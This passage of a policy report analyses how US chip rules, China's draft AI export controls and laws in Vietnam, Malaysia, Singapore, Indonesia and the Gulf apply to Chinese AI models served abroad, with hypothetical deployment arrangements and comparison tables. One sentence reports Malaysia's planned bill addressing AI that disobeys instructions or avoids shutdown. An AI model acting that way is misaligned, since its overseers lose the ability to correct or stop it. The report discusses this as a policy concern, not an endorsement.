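The first two rows can apply to a single request. Alibaba's "International" setting excludes mainland China, so Alibaba must already have put a copy of the model abroad to answer the programmer in Jakarta. Under the draft, answering her question wouldn't involve an export, but transferring the model would have. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that the transfer counts as an export even if the Chinese company keeps full control of the copy.

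An API that runs on servers in Hangzhou avoids the problem. The draft therefore slightly favours keeping both the servers and the records in China, which gives foreign regulators the least access.

### Whose servers count as Chinese

MOFCOM says that under automatic licensing, companies will basically be able to export as soon as they report. It offers automatic licences for a company's "own cloud" abroad and for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves.

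Many developers lease space or rent chips from non-Chinese firms instead. Alibaba could reasonably describe its servers in a leased Malaysian building as its own cloud. A start-up that rents Nvidia chips by the month from a Malaysian operator would have a much weaker case, because the operator's staff could in principle copy the weights. Akin notes that MOFCOM hasn't released all the details of these measures, so such a start-up can't yet know whether it would get a quick licence or wait for a full review.

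The US rule on rented chips gives developers a reason to license closed models to local hosts. They would most likely need the ordinary licence to do so. A foreign company would then hold the weights, and MOFCOM couldn't be sure of getting them back.

China's control over models trained abroad is even less clear. ByteDance has trained new models in Southeast Asia. Weights created in Malaysia haven't moved out of China, so under MOFCOM's test, using them to serve customers in Singapore might not be an export from China. But the training code and the model's design probably came from Beijing, and the draft covers both. MOFCOM also promises automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources, so it evidently expects some of this work to need a licence.

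The exclusion for devices has a similar gap. A phone maker in Vietnam could build a compressed Qwen model into its handsets, and every buyer would hold a copy of the weights. MOFCOM seems to be relying on the compressed model being much less capable than the original. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to assume that a model qualifies for the exclusion just because they call it a device model, since MOFCOM hasn't precisely defined "lightweight".

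### Published weights

The proposed controls do not cover AI technology that a developer has already published, as open weights or in an academic paper. Anyone can keep downloading Kimi K3, and an Indonesian company can host it without the Chinese government's permission.

Publishing a new model is different, because its weights are private technology inside China until they are released. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* lists open-source development among the activities that would get automatic licences, which would let exports go ahead once registered. So a developer with a new model of 3 trillion parameters would have to tell MOFCOM before releasing it. The Chinese government would then get advance notice of major open releases, which it lacks today, while foreign governments would learn of them when the public does.

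ChinaTalk suggests that developers have a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive, since anything public by then would be exempt. The registration duty slightly weakens that incentive, because a company that releases a listed model now should still register first.

Companies that publish a model's weights often keep the training code and their methods for running the model cheaply private. Moonshot, for example, could let Amazon use K3's public weights without an export licence, but might need one to hand over unpublished software that makes K3 run faster. That could matter in its talks with American cloud companies, because a host that runs the model less efficiently would earn less from it.

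### The ban on models trained on core data

The draft prohibits exporting a model that a company has trained on core data and then "provided as a service". An API is a service, so this seems to ban selling API access to such a model abroad, but MOFCOM says API access is not an export.

MOFCOM's statement covers only "restricted" large models, and a model trained on core data would be prohibited rather than restricted. One could therefore conclude that the statement's exclusion doesn't apply to such a model and that selling API access to it would break the ban. A ministry that wanted to protect state secrets might well want that result, since users can sometimes get a model to repeat parts of its training data with the right prompt.

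But the entry on important data has the same wording about services, and models under that entry are restricted, so the API exclusion does apply to them. The words "provided as a service" therefore can't by themselves make API access an export there. They more likely mean that the entry covers models in commercial use rather than in laboratory experiments. On that reading, a company couldn't send the weights of a model trained on core data abroad, but selling the model's answers from a server in China wouldn't be a technology export.

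The second reading fits the draft's structure better, but MOFCOM hasn't confirmed it. Either way, a careful developer would keep core data out of any model it sells abroad, because China's data laws already restrict the handling of core data and ordinary customers abroad don't need it.

It is similarly unclear from MOFCOM's answer whether a Chinese security company would have to apply for a licence to sell foreign customers API access to hacking tools that find software flaws. The exclusion is about large models, and the entry on finding software flaws is separate.

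### Manus and the sale of whole companies

A foreign buyer can also get a model by buying the company that owns it. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had begun in China and then moved to Singapore. ChinaTalk reports that China's commerce ministry reviewed the deal. It also reports that a security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ended with the two sides reversing it.

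The Chinese government undid the sale of Manus to an American buyer even though Manus had moved to Singapore. This is the best evidence that moving there doesn't take a developer out of Beijing's reach, and it should worry anyone who treats Z.ai's Singapore company as a separate business from its parent.

ChinaTalk interprets the duty to register changes of ownership as a way of writing the Manus case into the rules. Beijing could stop a similar sale by refusing an export licence instead of relying on its power to review investments. This would work only if the company owned technology on the list, but the draft includes several kinds of agent technology, such as planning tasks and using other software. The draft also covers changes of actual control, so a Gulf wealth fund seeking to take over a Chinese AI developer would have to consider it too.

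In the Manus case, Beijing stopped a transfer of ownership, which is different from supervising a service. Nothing in ChinaTalk's account suggests that the government was concerned about how foreign customers used Manus's AI agents.

### The first registrations

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies known to have registered. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account of China's state broadcaster reported that both had registered, completed open-source releases and licensed models for use abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. MiniMax's registration may have covered humain-m3, whose weights were due out that month, but the report doesn't name any models.

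The speed of these two cases is weak evidence that MOFCOM will keep its promise not to hold up ordinary business. State media had an incentive to publicise cases that went well, and a company whose registration had stalled would have had little to gain by saying so.

It is odd that these two companies registered, because neither is on ChinaTalk's list of developers with a model above 2 trillion parameters, and no Chinese model had reached 10^26 calculations. They may have had larger models that outsiders didn't know about. Otherwise, they presumably thought the ranking test or another entry applied to them, or they registered to be safe. If developers this far below the thresholds are registering, MOFCOM will learn about many more models than one would expect from the numbers in the draft.

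### What Beijing wants

MOFCOM gives safety as its first reason for the AI entries. It wants to keep dangerous technology away from criminals and terrorists and to make sure humans stay in control of AI. It also says it wants to encourage open-source development, that most AI technology will remain free to export, and that the changes don't target any country.

Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, gave Global Times a more commercial reason for updating the Catalogue. He said other countries restrict China's research while trying to force it to hand over technology, and that the updates stop them from "cherry-picking" the best of it. ChinaTalk also describes a mix of aims, protecting both intellectual property and the state. It notes that in recent years the Catalogue has mostly listed technologies that other countries depend on China for,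 such as rare earth processing, and that China can use as leverage.

Safety explains the entries on malicious code well, but protecting know-how explains much better why the controls leave API access alone and why they use a threshold of 2 trillion parameters. API customers can use a model without learning how to make one, and Chinese companies have the most to lose if the know-how in their largest unpublished models gets out. If Beijing were mainly worried about what foreigners might do with a powerful model, it would be unlikely to leave API access alone, since an attacker can do harm with a hosted model too. Models also don't become dangerous at 2 trillion parameters.

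The leverage theory is harder to judge. Beijing would have little leverage over customers who can download an open model, and it has proposed making open releases easy. It would have more over a foreign company that relies on a closed Qwen model, particularly if Alibaba needed a new licence for each version it sent abroad. MOFCOM could slow automatic licences or stop offering them without changing the Catalogue's list of technologies. Companies and host governments should probably watch how MOFCOM uses that discretion more closely than they watch the thresholds.

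Members of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization may get better terms than other countries. MOFCOM promises extra help with exports needed for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making among members. A ministry in Southeast Asia or the Gulf that wanted its own copy of an unpublished Chinese model might therefore get the licence more easily if its country had joined.

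## What host countries can require

The US and Chinese governments don't check a Chinese model's answers to a shopper in Jakarta, so that job falls to Indonesia. Host governments have one advantage over both, because the business that uses the model is usually on their territory.

Vietnam appears to have a general AI law in force, but Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia appear not to. Those five rely on older laws about personal data, banking and the internet, together with voluntary guidance. For example, ASEAN's 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics recommends risk assessments and human oversight, but developers are not legally required to follow it.

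### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and was the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia, according to *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026). It covers foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam (*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, government translation, VGP, 2026), so Alibaba can't avoid it just by serving Vietnamese customers from Singapore. The law exempts AI used solely for defence, security or cryptography.

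Most of the duties fall on the "provider", which is whoever puts an AI system on the market or into use under its own name, even if someone else developed it. A "deployer" uses a system in its business and has fewer duties. An online retailer in Hanoi that builds a support tool on Qwen and puts its own brand on it may well be the provider. If the retailer adds another company's finished chatbot to its website, it is more likely to be a deployer. Conventus Law gives the example of a bank that uses a foreign credit scoring system as a deployer. In both of the retailer's cases, the Vietnamese authorities have a local company to question.

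It is less clear what they can demand of the model's seller. The law sorts AI into three levels of risk, but the implementing decree applies these levels only to systems. A model counts only as a component of a particular system, according to Nam Dương in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*. So the retailer has to classify its support tool, while Alibaba probably doesn't have to classify Qwen. An API with its own filters is arguably already a system, because the law defines "system" very broadly. If the ministry in charge took that view, it could deal with Alibaba directly.

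The retailer's tool would probably be medium-risk, a level for systems that people might mistake for a human. The provider must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before putting the tool into use, but nobody has to test it first. The provider must also design the tool so that shoppers know they are talking to a machine.

Vietnam requires high-risk systems to be assessed before use. The prime minister's list of these systems has 46 entries, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Identifies 46 High-Risk AI Systems Under New AI Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that the list took effect on 15 August. It includes systems for education, health care, banking and the legal system. A recognised outside organisation must assess some of the listed systems, and providers can assess the rest themselves.

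The lawyers Dang and Le explain in *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* that the decree generally excludes two kinds of system from the high-risk group: those that only collect, sort or translate data, and those whose results a person independently reviews before any decision takes effect. A bank in Hanoi could therefore use DeepSeek to recommend which loans to approve without falling into the high-risk group, provided that its loan officers really reviewed each case. Approving 300 recommendations a day would presumably not count as independent review, but a regulator would have to visit the bank to find out whether this was happening.

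The law gives officials fairly good access to records. Providers of high-risk systems must keep logs and technical files, and an inspector can demand logs, training data and other information needed to establish what caused an incident. The retailer can supply its own logs but has never had Qwen's training data. Alibaba has that data but might need Beijing's approval to hand it over if it is in China. Outside an investigation, companies explaining how their systems work don't have to reveal source code or the model's parameters.

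Officials can also suspend a system if its provider has classified it dishonestly, and can order a suspension or recall after a serious incident. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health care, education and finance. Before those deadlines, officials can still stop a system that threatens serious harm.

### What Vietnam asks of foreign sellers

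Vietnam requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a legal point of contact in the country. If the system needs outside certification, the provider must also have a business presence or an authorised representative there. A foreign company that sells only general API access probably doesn't have to meet either requirement.

Vietnam's government had considered stricter rules. MLex's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* reports that a redraft of the law dropped requirements for foreign providers to register and to keep data in the country. According to Digital Policy Alert, the ministry proposed a local operations requirement for the implementing decree in February 2026, but the final version did not include it. The government evidently considered it more important to keep foreign AI companies selling in Vietnam than to have all of them open an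 office there.

Under the strictest provision, Vietnam's prime minister can list important AI applications in essential sectors that must run on the country's national AI infrastructure. An API served from Hangzhou or Singapore couldn't meet that condition, however good its filters, but a downloaded copy of the same Chinese model might. The rule would therefore push public services towards open-weight models.

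Penalties are the weakest part of Vietnam's AI law, which leaves the amounts to the government. A November 2025 draft had set a maximum fine of 2 billion dong (under $100,000) for organisations, rising to 2% of the previous year's revenue for serious violations and 2% of global revenue for repeat offenders, according to CafeF's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

Other decrees fill some of the gap. One from August 2026 sets penalties for breaching cybersecurity and personal data rules (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, *Mức xử phạt vi phạm hành chính đối với hành vi*, 2026). Another, in force since 22 November, covers the digital technology industry and penalises companies that knowingly help others break that industry's rules by supplying them with digital services. According to Báo Mới's *Chính phủ quy định mức xử phạt vi phạm hành chính*, the decree's maximum fine for an organisation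 is 200 million dong (less than $10,000), which is unlikely to worry a company as large as Alibaba.

The rule on compensation may have more effect, though mostly on Vietnamese companies. If a high-risk system harms someone even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer pays the victim first and can then reclaim the money from the provider or developer, subject to their contract. A hospital in Hanoi that used DeepSeek's API would have to compensate the patient and then seek repayment from DeepSeek in Hangzhou, under terms that cap DeepSeek's liability at 12 months of the hospital's spending.

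The law's bans are vaguer than its technical duties and could reach further. They cover deceptive deepfakes and false content that could seriously harm national security or public order. Le quotes lawyers who think the bans are deliberately broad and give the authorities extensive enforcement powers. The authorities might hold a seller responsible for what a user tricked its model into producing. Vietnam could therefore act against a Chinese model without relying on its rules about risk levels, but the same vagueness would also let it act against a model for answering political questions too freely.

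### Malaysia's AI bill

Malaysia has no comparable law yet. In February 2026, Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo said the AI Governance Bill would reach parliament that year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI Governance Bill to be tabled in Parliament this year* (2026). By October, he expected the bill to reach parliament in early 2027.

The bill would cover developers and deployers across an AI system's whole life cycle, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). High-risk systems would face testing, stricter safety controls and human oversight (The Star, *Gobind*, 2026). Companies would have to manage risks in advance, and the government would learn of AI incidents through a new reporting system. Gobind also wants the bill to deal with AI that disobeys instructions or avoids being shut down, as Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi,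 penyalahgunaan identiti* reported in late October.

These are ministers' descriptions of an unfinished bill, and they don't settle whether a foreign API seller would need a representative in Malaysia. That may matter more than anything the ministers mention. Until parliament passes the bill, the government is relying on existing laws against misuse, according to *Govt To Adopt "Two-Pronged" Approach With AI Governance Bill*.

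One of those laws, Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act of 2010, could cover some Chinese sellers because of where their chips are. It applies to companies established in Malaysia and to foreign ones that use equipment there to process personal data. A Chinese developer that answered shoppers' questions on rented chips in Johor might therefore come under the act, but probably wouldn't if it answered them from Hangzhou. An API seller usually handles the shoppers' data on behalf of the shop, though, so it might have to do little more than keep the data secure. The act also exempts Malaysia's federal and state governments, which are among the customers with the most sensitive data.

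### What Malaysia knows about its data centres

Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose more about their business. On 12 November 2026 Johari Abdul Ghani, the investment, trade and industry minister, said that a planned law would require them to report their electricity use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on) they import. Companies applying to build a data centre would also have to name its operator and location, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Digital Ministry is drafting a separate data centre bill, which it expects to bring to parliament in 2027.

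Johari told The Star that the disclosure duty will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, in a report carried by The Jakarta Post as *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). That suits the duty's main purpose of showing Washington that restricted chips stay in Malaysia, but it suits AI oversight much less well. If a Chinese company ran its API on Huawei chips in Johor, the data centre might not have to declare them, even though Malaysian customers would be getting the same model.

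Neither a data center's chip count nor its power use would show which models it is running. Tom's Hardware called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power consumption alone, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*.

Johari's ministry doesn't yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers, but it is collecting them. Malaysian rules don't require a data centre to name its end users. People in the industry think about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market (The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*). Nvidia requires more from its cloud partners in Malaysia than the government does. They must give Nvidia some information about their customers and limit Chinese business to 49% of their services.

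The operators may not know who ultimately uses the computing either. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, points out that many of them sell only space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own chips. Confidentiality agreements often prevent these operators from passing on what they do know. A useful disclosure law would have to require both operators and tenants to report.

### The advice about Megaspeed

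A recent case shows how quickly Malaysia can act when Washington is concerned about a foreign supplier. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre company under investigation over where its Nvidia chips went. In early November, Johari said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. On 24 November, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, and Malaysia said its investment agency would advise every data centre not to host them, lease them space or provide them services.

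One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had helped finance Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL-owned data centre in Johor. YTL's power company denied that its data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers.

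Malaysia was advising its data centres, though not ordering them, to shut out a company from the Alibaba group. This is the closest it seems to have come to acting against a Chinese AI supplier. The advice followed an American list and concerned chips. Alibaba could still sell Qwen to Malaysian customers from Singapore.

### Singapore and Indonesia

Singapore's AI governance frameworks are voluntary, so a developer can start selling a model there without testing it. The country's Personal Data Protection Act of 2012 is binding and applies to organisations that handle personal data in Singapore, even if they have no office there. They can send data abroad only if it will have protection comparable to the act's. Fines can reach 10% of a company's annual turnover in Singapore. As in Malaysia, a company that only processes data for a customer has fewer duties.

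Singapore's power over Chinese AI providers comes more from their presence there than from its AI rules. Z.ai signs its contracts through a Singapore company, and Alibaba stores requests from its international customers there. Singapore can inspect those companies, demand records and take them to court. Customers in Jakarta would benefit only if Singapore chose to use these powers to protect people in other countries, and its regulators have no obvious duty to do that.

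Banks face tighter rules. Singapore's central bank holds a bank responsible for the services it buys and requires it to secure audit rights over important ones. A bank would probably have to negotiate those rights with an API seller instead of accepting its standard terms. That favours big cloud companies, which are used to such requests.

Indonesia also has no general AI law, but a 2020 ministerial regulation requires foreign companies that offer online services there to register and to give the authorities access to data or systems for supervision and criminal investigations. The government can block companies that refuse. In July 2022 it temporarily blocked PayPal and the games platform Steam, among others, because they had not registered.

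Blocking works less well against an API than against a website. If Indonesia blocked DeepSeek's API address, the shop in Jakarta could run its support tool on a server in Singapore and send its requests from there. Indonesia could still regulate the shop. Its 2022 data protection law applies to the shop and to foreign companies whose actions have legal consequences in Indonesia, with fines of up to 2% of annual revenue. A 2019 regulation generally requires public bodies to keep data in Indonesia, so a ministry that sent citizens' records to an API in Hangzhou would probably break it.

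### The Gulf

The 2021 data protection laws of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia apply to some foreign companies that handle local residents' data. The Saudi law, amended in 2023, allows fines of up to 5 million riyals ($1.3 million). Neither law requires safety tests for AI models.

Some narrower Emirati rules matter more to a buyer. A 2019 law restricts sending patients' data abroad, so a hospital in Dubai would need to check that an exception applied before sending it to an API in Singapore. Dubai's financial free zone has had its own rules on AI and personal data since 2023, which differ from those elsewhere in the city. Companies in the zone must tell people when an autonomous system processes their data.

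Ownership may give Gulf governments more control than these laws do. Saudi Arabia's wealth fund owns Humain, so the state can presumably have the company test, change or withdraw its MiniMax-based model without using any AI law. The state has no such control over a Riyadh shop's account with DeepSeek.

To attract foreign governments and companies, Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let certain data centres in the kingdom operate under other countries' laws. If a Chinese cloud company ever got such an arrangement, Saudi regulators would have limited power over the data on its servers there.

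### The four powers compared

| | Demand tests before use | See how people use the model | Stop the service | Punish a seller with no local office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Yes, for high-risk systems but probably not for a model alone | Logs and files from providers and deployers | Suspension or recall | In law, but fines are hard to collect |
| Malaysia | Not until the AI bill passes | Mainly through local companies | Orders to local companies, or blocking | Mainly if it uses equipment in Malaysia |
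| Singapore | No general power | Good access to companies there, such as Z.ai's | Strong against companies there, weaker against others | In law for personal data, but fines are hard to collect |
| Indonesia | No general power | Foreign services must give access on request | Blocking | Blocking works better than fines |
| UAE | No general power | Local companies, under rules that vary by zone | Orders to local companies, or blocking | Limited in practice |
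| Saudi Arabia | No general power, except through ownership | Good for Humain, weak for foreign APIs | Strong for Humain, blocking for others | In law for personal data, but fines are hard to collect |

The entries in the third column are stronger than those in the second because an internet regulator can have a site blocked in a day without understanding the model behind it. To see how people use a model, officials need saved text, which Z.ai says it doesn't keep for business customers. The most practical solution is to require the local business to keep its own record of its tool's prompts and responses. Vietnam already requires something similar for high-risk systems.

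There seems to be no public case in which any of these six governments ordered a Chinese model off the market. The nearest precedent is from January 2026, when Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Both restored access within weeks, after the company promised changes. This is good evidence that governments of medium-sized markets can get a response from a foreign developer, at least when the harm is obvious and other countries are also complaining. A government would find it harder to act against a model that had only failed a hacking test.

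### Who can test the models

A government that wants its own test results has few places to get them. Singapore is probably the best equipped. In 2024 it made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. That year its media development authority had people from nine Asian countries test four language models for cultural bias, but none were from Chinese developers.

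Malaysia has also set up an institute, through its Digital Ministry and a company called Malaysia AI Berhad. The institute's work includes safety standards, risk assessments and incident reporting, according to El Balad's *ماليزيا تطرح مشروع قانون لحوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), which relays a report from the Malaysian news agency Bernama. In Vietnam, outside organisations will assess some high-risk systems. Neither Singapore's institute nor Malaysia's seems to have published safety results for a leading Chinese model.

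Host countries could regularly check the paid APIs that local businesses use, testing them in Malay, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. This could add much more than repeating the British and American hacking tests, whose results are already public. A few people with ordinary customer accounts could do the checks without a large laboratory.

### Choice, leverage and staff

Many governments in Southeast Asia and the Gulf see a choice of suppliers as their best protection against both the United States and China. If Washington cuts off an American model, as it did in June 2026, customers can switch to a Chinese one, and if Beijing tightens its licences, they can switch back. Having a choice also makes oversight more credible, because a health ministry can realistically threaten to remove a model only if its hospitals have another one ready.

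Being able to switch suppliers doesn't let a country supervise them. If a shop in Jakarta switches from DeepSeek to Claude, it faces different risks, but the Indonesian government still can't see either company's logs.

The evidence partly supports sceptics who argue that these markets are too small and their regulators too short of staff to do more. DeepSeek told Italy, which has a bigger economy than any of these six countries, that European data law did not apply to the company. Malaysia's trade ministry doesn't know who is using the computing power in the country's data centres. Vietnam wrote its AI law in three months, and industry groups complained that they had too little time to analyse it. Vietnamese officials must now handle notifications from every company with a medium- or high-risk system, while developers release new models every few weeks.

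Data centre permits give governments some leverage, and Malaysia probably has the most. Johari put the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts (The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). The energy ministry expects the whole country to need only 22,500 megawatts in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*). Only 55 of the 117 had begun operating by November. Malaysia can't give all of them full power any time soon, so it can reasonably ask those it prioritises to identify their tenants and keep records.

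Malaysia could lose a lot of investment if it asks for too much. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and a developer that disliked the conditions could rent in Thailand or Indonesia instead. Permits are also a poor way to control an API whose servers are in another country.

Procurement avoids that problem, because a government can set conditions for what it buys no matter where the servers are. A ministry could refuse any model without published safety tests, require the seller to keep logs where local officials can access them, and insist on a local company that will take responsibility for faults. Vietnam already requires public agencies that use high-risk AI to write an impact assessment and publish most of it. Alibaba and Huawei would probably accept such terms to win government contracts. DeepSeek, which sells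 mostly through standard online terms, might decide that one ministry's business isn't worth the trouble.

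## How the controls combine and what has been proposed

The American and Chinese rules cover different things, so a developer can comply with one country's rules and still break the other's. Suppose a Beijing company has trained a new model with 2.5 trillion parameters in China, using ordinary data, and hasn't published its weights. The company isn't on any American blacklist. A retailer in Kuala Lumpur wants to use the model to answer customers' questions.

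The developer could serve the retailer from China, from 1,000 Nvidia H100s that it rents in Johor, or from its own Johor data centre, which uses Huawei chips. It could also license the weights to a Malaysian-owned company that runs them on its own Nvidia chips. If the developer later published the weights, the same company could keep running them without the developer's involvement.

### One model, five arrangements

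In the tables below, "settled" means that a rule is in force and reasonably clear. "Draft" means that the answer depends on rules that China or Malaysia has only proposed. "Disputed" means that lawyers doubt a rule or that its wording leaves the answer open.

| Arrangement | US rules | Chinese rules | Malaysian rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| API from servers in China | Sending Nvidia chips there needs a licence, but selling the API doesn't (settled) | API access is not a technology export (draft) | The data protection law binds the retailer, not a developer with no equipment in Malaysia (settled) |
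| API from US chips rented in Johor | The data centre needs a licence to rent out this many chips (disputed) | Moving the weights to Johor is an export, and a quick licence is uncertain (draft) | The data law binds the retailer and perhaps the developer, through the chips it rents (disputed) |
| API from the developer's own Huawei chips in Johor | BIS warns that using these chips anywhere may break US rules (disputed) | Moving the weights is an export, with an automatic licence (draft) | The data law binds the retailer and the developer's local company (settled) |
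| Weights licensed to a Malaysian host | The host needs a licence for new Nvidia chips, but not to run the model (settled) | The developer must register now (settled) and would later need an ordinary licence (draft) | The data law binds the retailer and the host (settled) |
| Same host, after the weights are public | As above (settled) | No control on weights already published (draft) | As above (settled) |

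Small changes to the deal could alter some of these answers. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out that the API exemption covers only the use of the model. If the developer also sent the retailer model files or controlled technical documents to help with installation, the developer would have to check those separately.

The US rule on rented chips could also cover the Malaysian host if it did more than run the model. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule covers customers outside China that take part in training for a Chinese company or provide models to one. If the host retrained the model on Malay text and sent the improved weights back to the developer in Beijing, American officials could argue that it was using its chips on the developer's behalf.

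China's temporary registration requirement clearly applies to the licensing deal, because Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights as an example of what companies must register. It is less clear whether the developer must register when it copies the weights to its own servers in Johor, since it is neither selling nor licensing them. Akin says it is unsettled which activities companies must register.

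The second table shows which governments hold each of the four powers of oversight.

| Arrangement | Require tests | See how people use the model | Stop the service | Punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API from China | Malaysia, for the retailer's tool (draft) | China, from the developer's records; Malaysia, from the retailer's (settled) | China, by ordering the developer; Malaysia, by blocking the address (settled) | China, the developer; Malaysia, the retailer (settled) |
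| Rented US chips in Johor | Malaysia, for the retailer's tool (draft) | Malaysia, from local companies; China, if staff in Beijing can log in (disputed) | The US, by refusing a licence (disputed); China and Malaysia, by ordering companies (settled) | The US, the data centre (disputed); Malaysia, the data centre; China, the developer (settled) |
| Own Huawei chips in Johor | Malaysia, for the retailer's tool (draft) | Malaysia, from the local company; China, from its parent (disputed) | China and Malaysia, by ordering the developer (settled) | China and Malaysia, the developer (settled) |
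| Licensed Malaysian host | Malaysia, for the host and the retailer (draft) | Malaysia, from the host's logs (settled) | Malaysia, by ordering the host (settled); China, before the weights leave (draft) | Malaysia, the host (settled); China, the developer, for an unlicensed export (draft) |
| Same host, public weights | Malaysia, for the host and the retailer (draft) | Malaysia, from the host's logs (settled) | Malaysia, by ordering the host (settled) | Malaysia, the host (settled) |

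No government currently has to test the model before the retailer uses it. Malaysia's planned AI law might not change that, because it would require tests for high-risk systems, and the retailer's support tool may not count as one.

Renting American chips in Johor is the only arrangement that gives all three governments some power to stop the developer's service. The US rule and China's draft both make that arrangement harder. The data centre would need an American licence, and the developer might have to persuade MOFCOM that rented machines count as its "own cloud". The US and China are each trying to protect their own technology, but they are discouraging the arrangement that gives them the most combined oversight.

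### Where the supply might move

There are no figures yet on how developers are responding to the two sets of rules, so any claim about a shift in supply is an inference from their incentives.

**Servers in mainland China.** China's draft would not restrict API access, and the American rules also favour this option. In January 2026, BIS opened H200 sales to China to case-by-case approval but kept a presumption of refusal for Chinese companies that want advanced chips in other countries. The developer therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one it owns in Johor. Renting in Johor falls in between, since BIS will also decide those applications case by case.

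The main evidence against a big move to the mainland is that Chinese developers are short of chips there and would be unwise to give up overseas capacity. Some customers also want their data kept out of China. Distance matters less, because it adds only a fraction of a second to an answer that takes several seconds to generate. DeepSeek already appears to serve foreign users from China and could easily continue to do so. Alibaba has marketed regional hosting as an advantage and would lose more by moving.

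**Huawei chips abroad.** China's promised automatic licences would make it fairly easy to use Huawei chips abroad. MOFCOM has told the press that the draft doesn't cover products made with the listed technologies, so it shouldn't stop Huawei from shipping finished servers. But the draft does cover computing cluster technology, so a company might need an automatic licence for the know-how that makes thousands of chips work together.

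A general switch to Huawei seems implausible, though a few data centres for Chinese cloud companies seem plausible. Supply is again the best reason for doubt, since Huawei has plenty of buyers at home. Malaysia's quick withdrawal of its Huawei announcement in 2025 also suggests that host governments are reluctant to test the American warning.

**Small sites below the American threshold** are technically feasible even for a very large model. If the hypothetical model has the same ratio of file size to parameters as Kimi K3, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so one working copy needs three servers, or 24 chips. The 757 chips that the developer could rent without a licence would hold 31 copies, each serving different customers.

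The other American rules make this less attractive. Under the older control, as BIS reads it, a developer with 757 chips would have to be in a site with at least 1,514 chips. Nvidia's own limit on its partners' Chinese business has a similar effect. A Malaysian operator also needs a licence for any new Nvidia chips, however few of them it rents to Chinese customers.

The most likely version is therefore a Chinese developer with a minority share of several large data centres that already have their chips. Katten advises operators to add up each customer group's computing across linked sites. Honest operators who do this should catch the most obvious attempts to split an order, but they might miss a developer that rents through unrelated brokers. Katten lists opaque reseller arrangements as a possible trigger for the licence requirement.

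**Local hosts of published weights.** Neither country's rules do much to stop a Malaysian company from running a model that anyone can download. IT之家 reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed open releases since China announced its draft, so Beijing hasn't closed this route. Local hosting is the only one of the four shifts that would end the developer's control.

Chinese developers are becoming more selective about what they publish. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba has kept its flagship Qwen model closed. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the draft export ban influenced these decisions. Alibaba had commercial reasons for its choice, and Tencent may have been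 concerned about safety, since its chief AI scientist has warned that models will soon be able to do real harm.

These changes matter to Malaysia whether customers use the models through an API or download them. China's draft may already be making Chinese models safer for foreigners, even though it is not yet law and exempts the API that most of them would use. When a developer removes a dangerous ability during training, downloaded copies lack it too, whereas an API filter does not apply to them.

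In December 2025, Stanford HAI warned that the Chinese government might not continue to support open-weight models. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute finds it unclear what MOFCOM's promise of quick approval for open releases will mean in practice (cited in Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). If MOFCOM starts asking questions before it approves a release, developers will probably publish fewer of their largest models.

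BIS may grant some of the licences that existing data centres need by 17 February, which would be a small change but is the most likely one in the next few months. In May, BIS assured operators that they could keep using their chips. That assurance doesn't override the deadline, but it suggests that BIS is reluctant to shut down working data centres.

In the longer term, the market could split, with developers serving their best closed models from China or from data centres they own, and local companies hosting the open ones. This would give Beijing more control over closed models and host countries more control over open ones. Washington would have less control over both, because fewer models would depend on a Chinese company renting American chips.

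### Customer checks by API sellers

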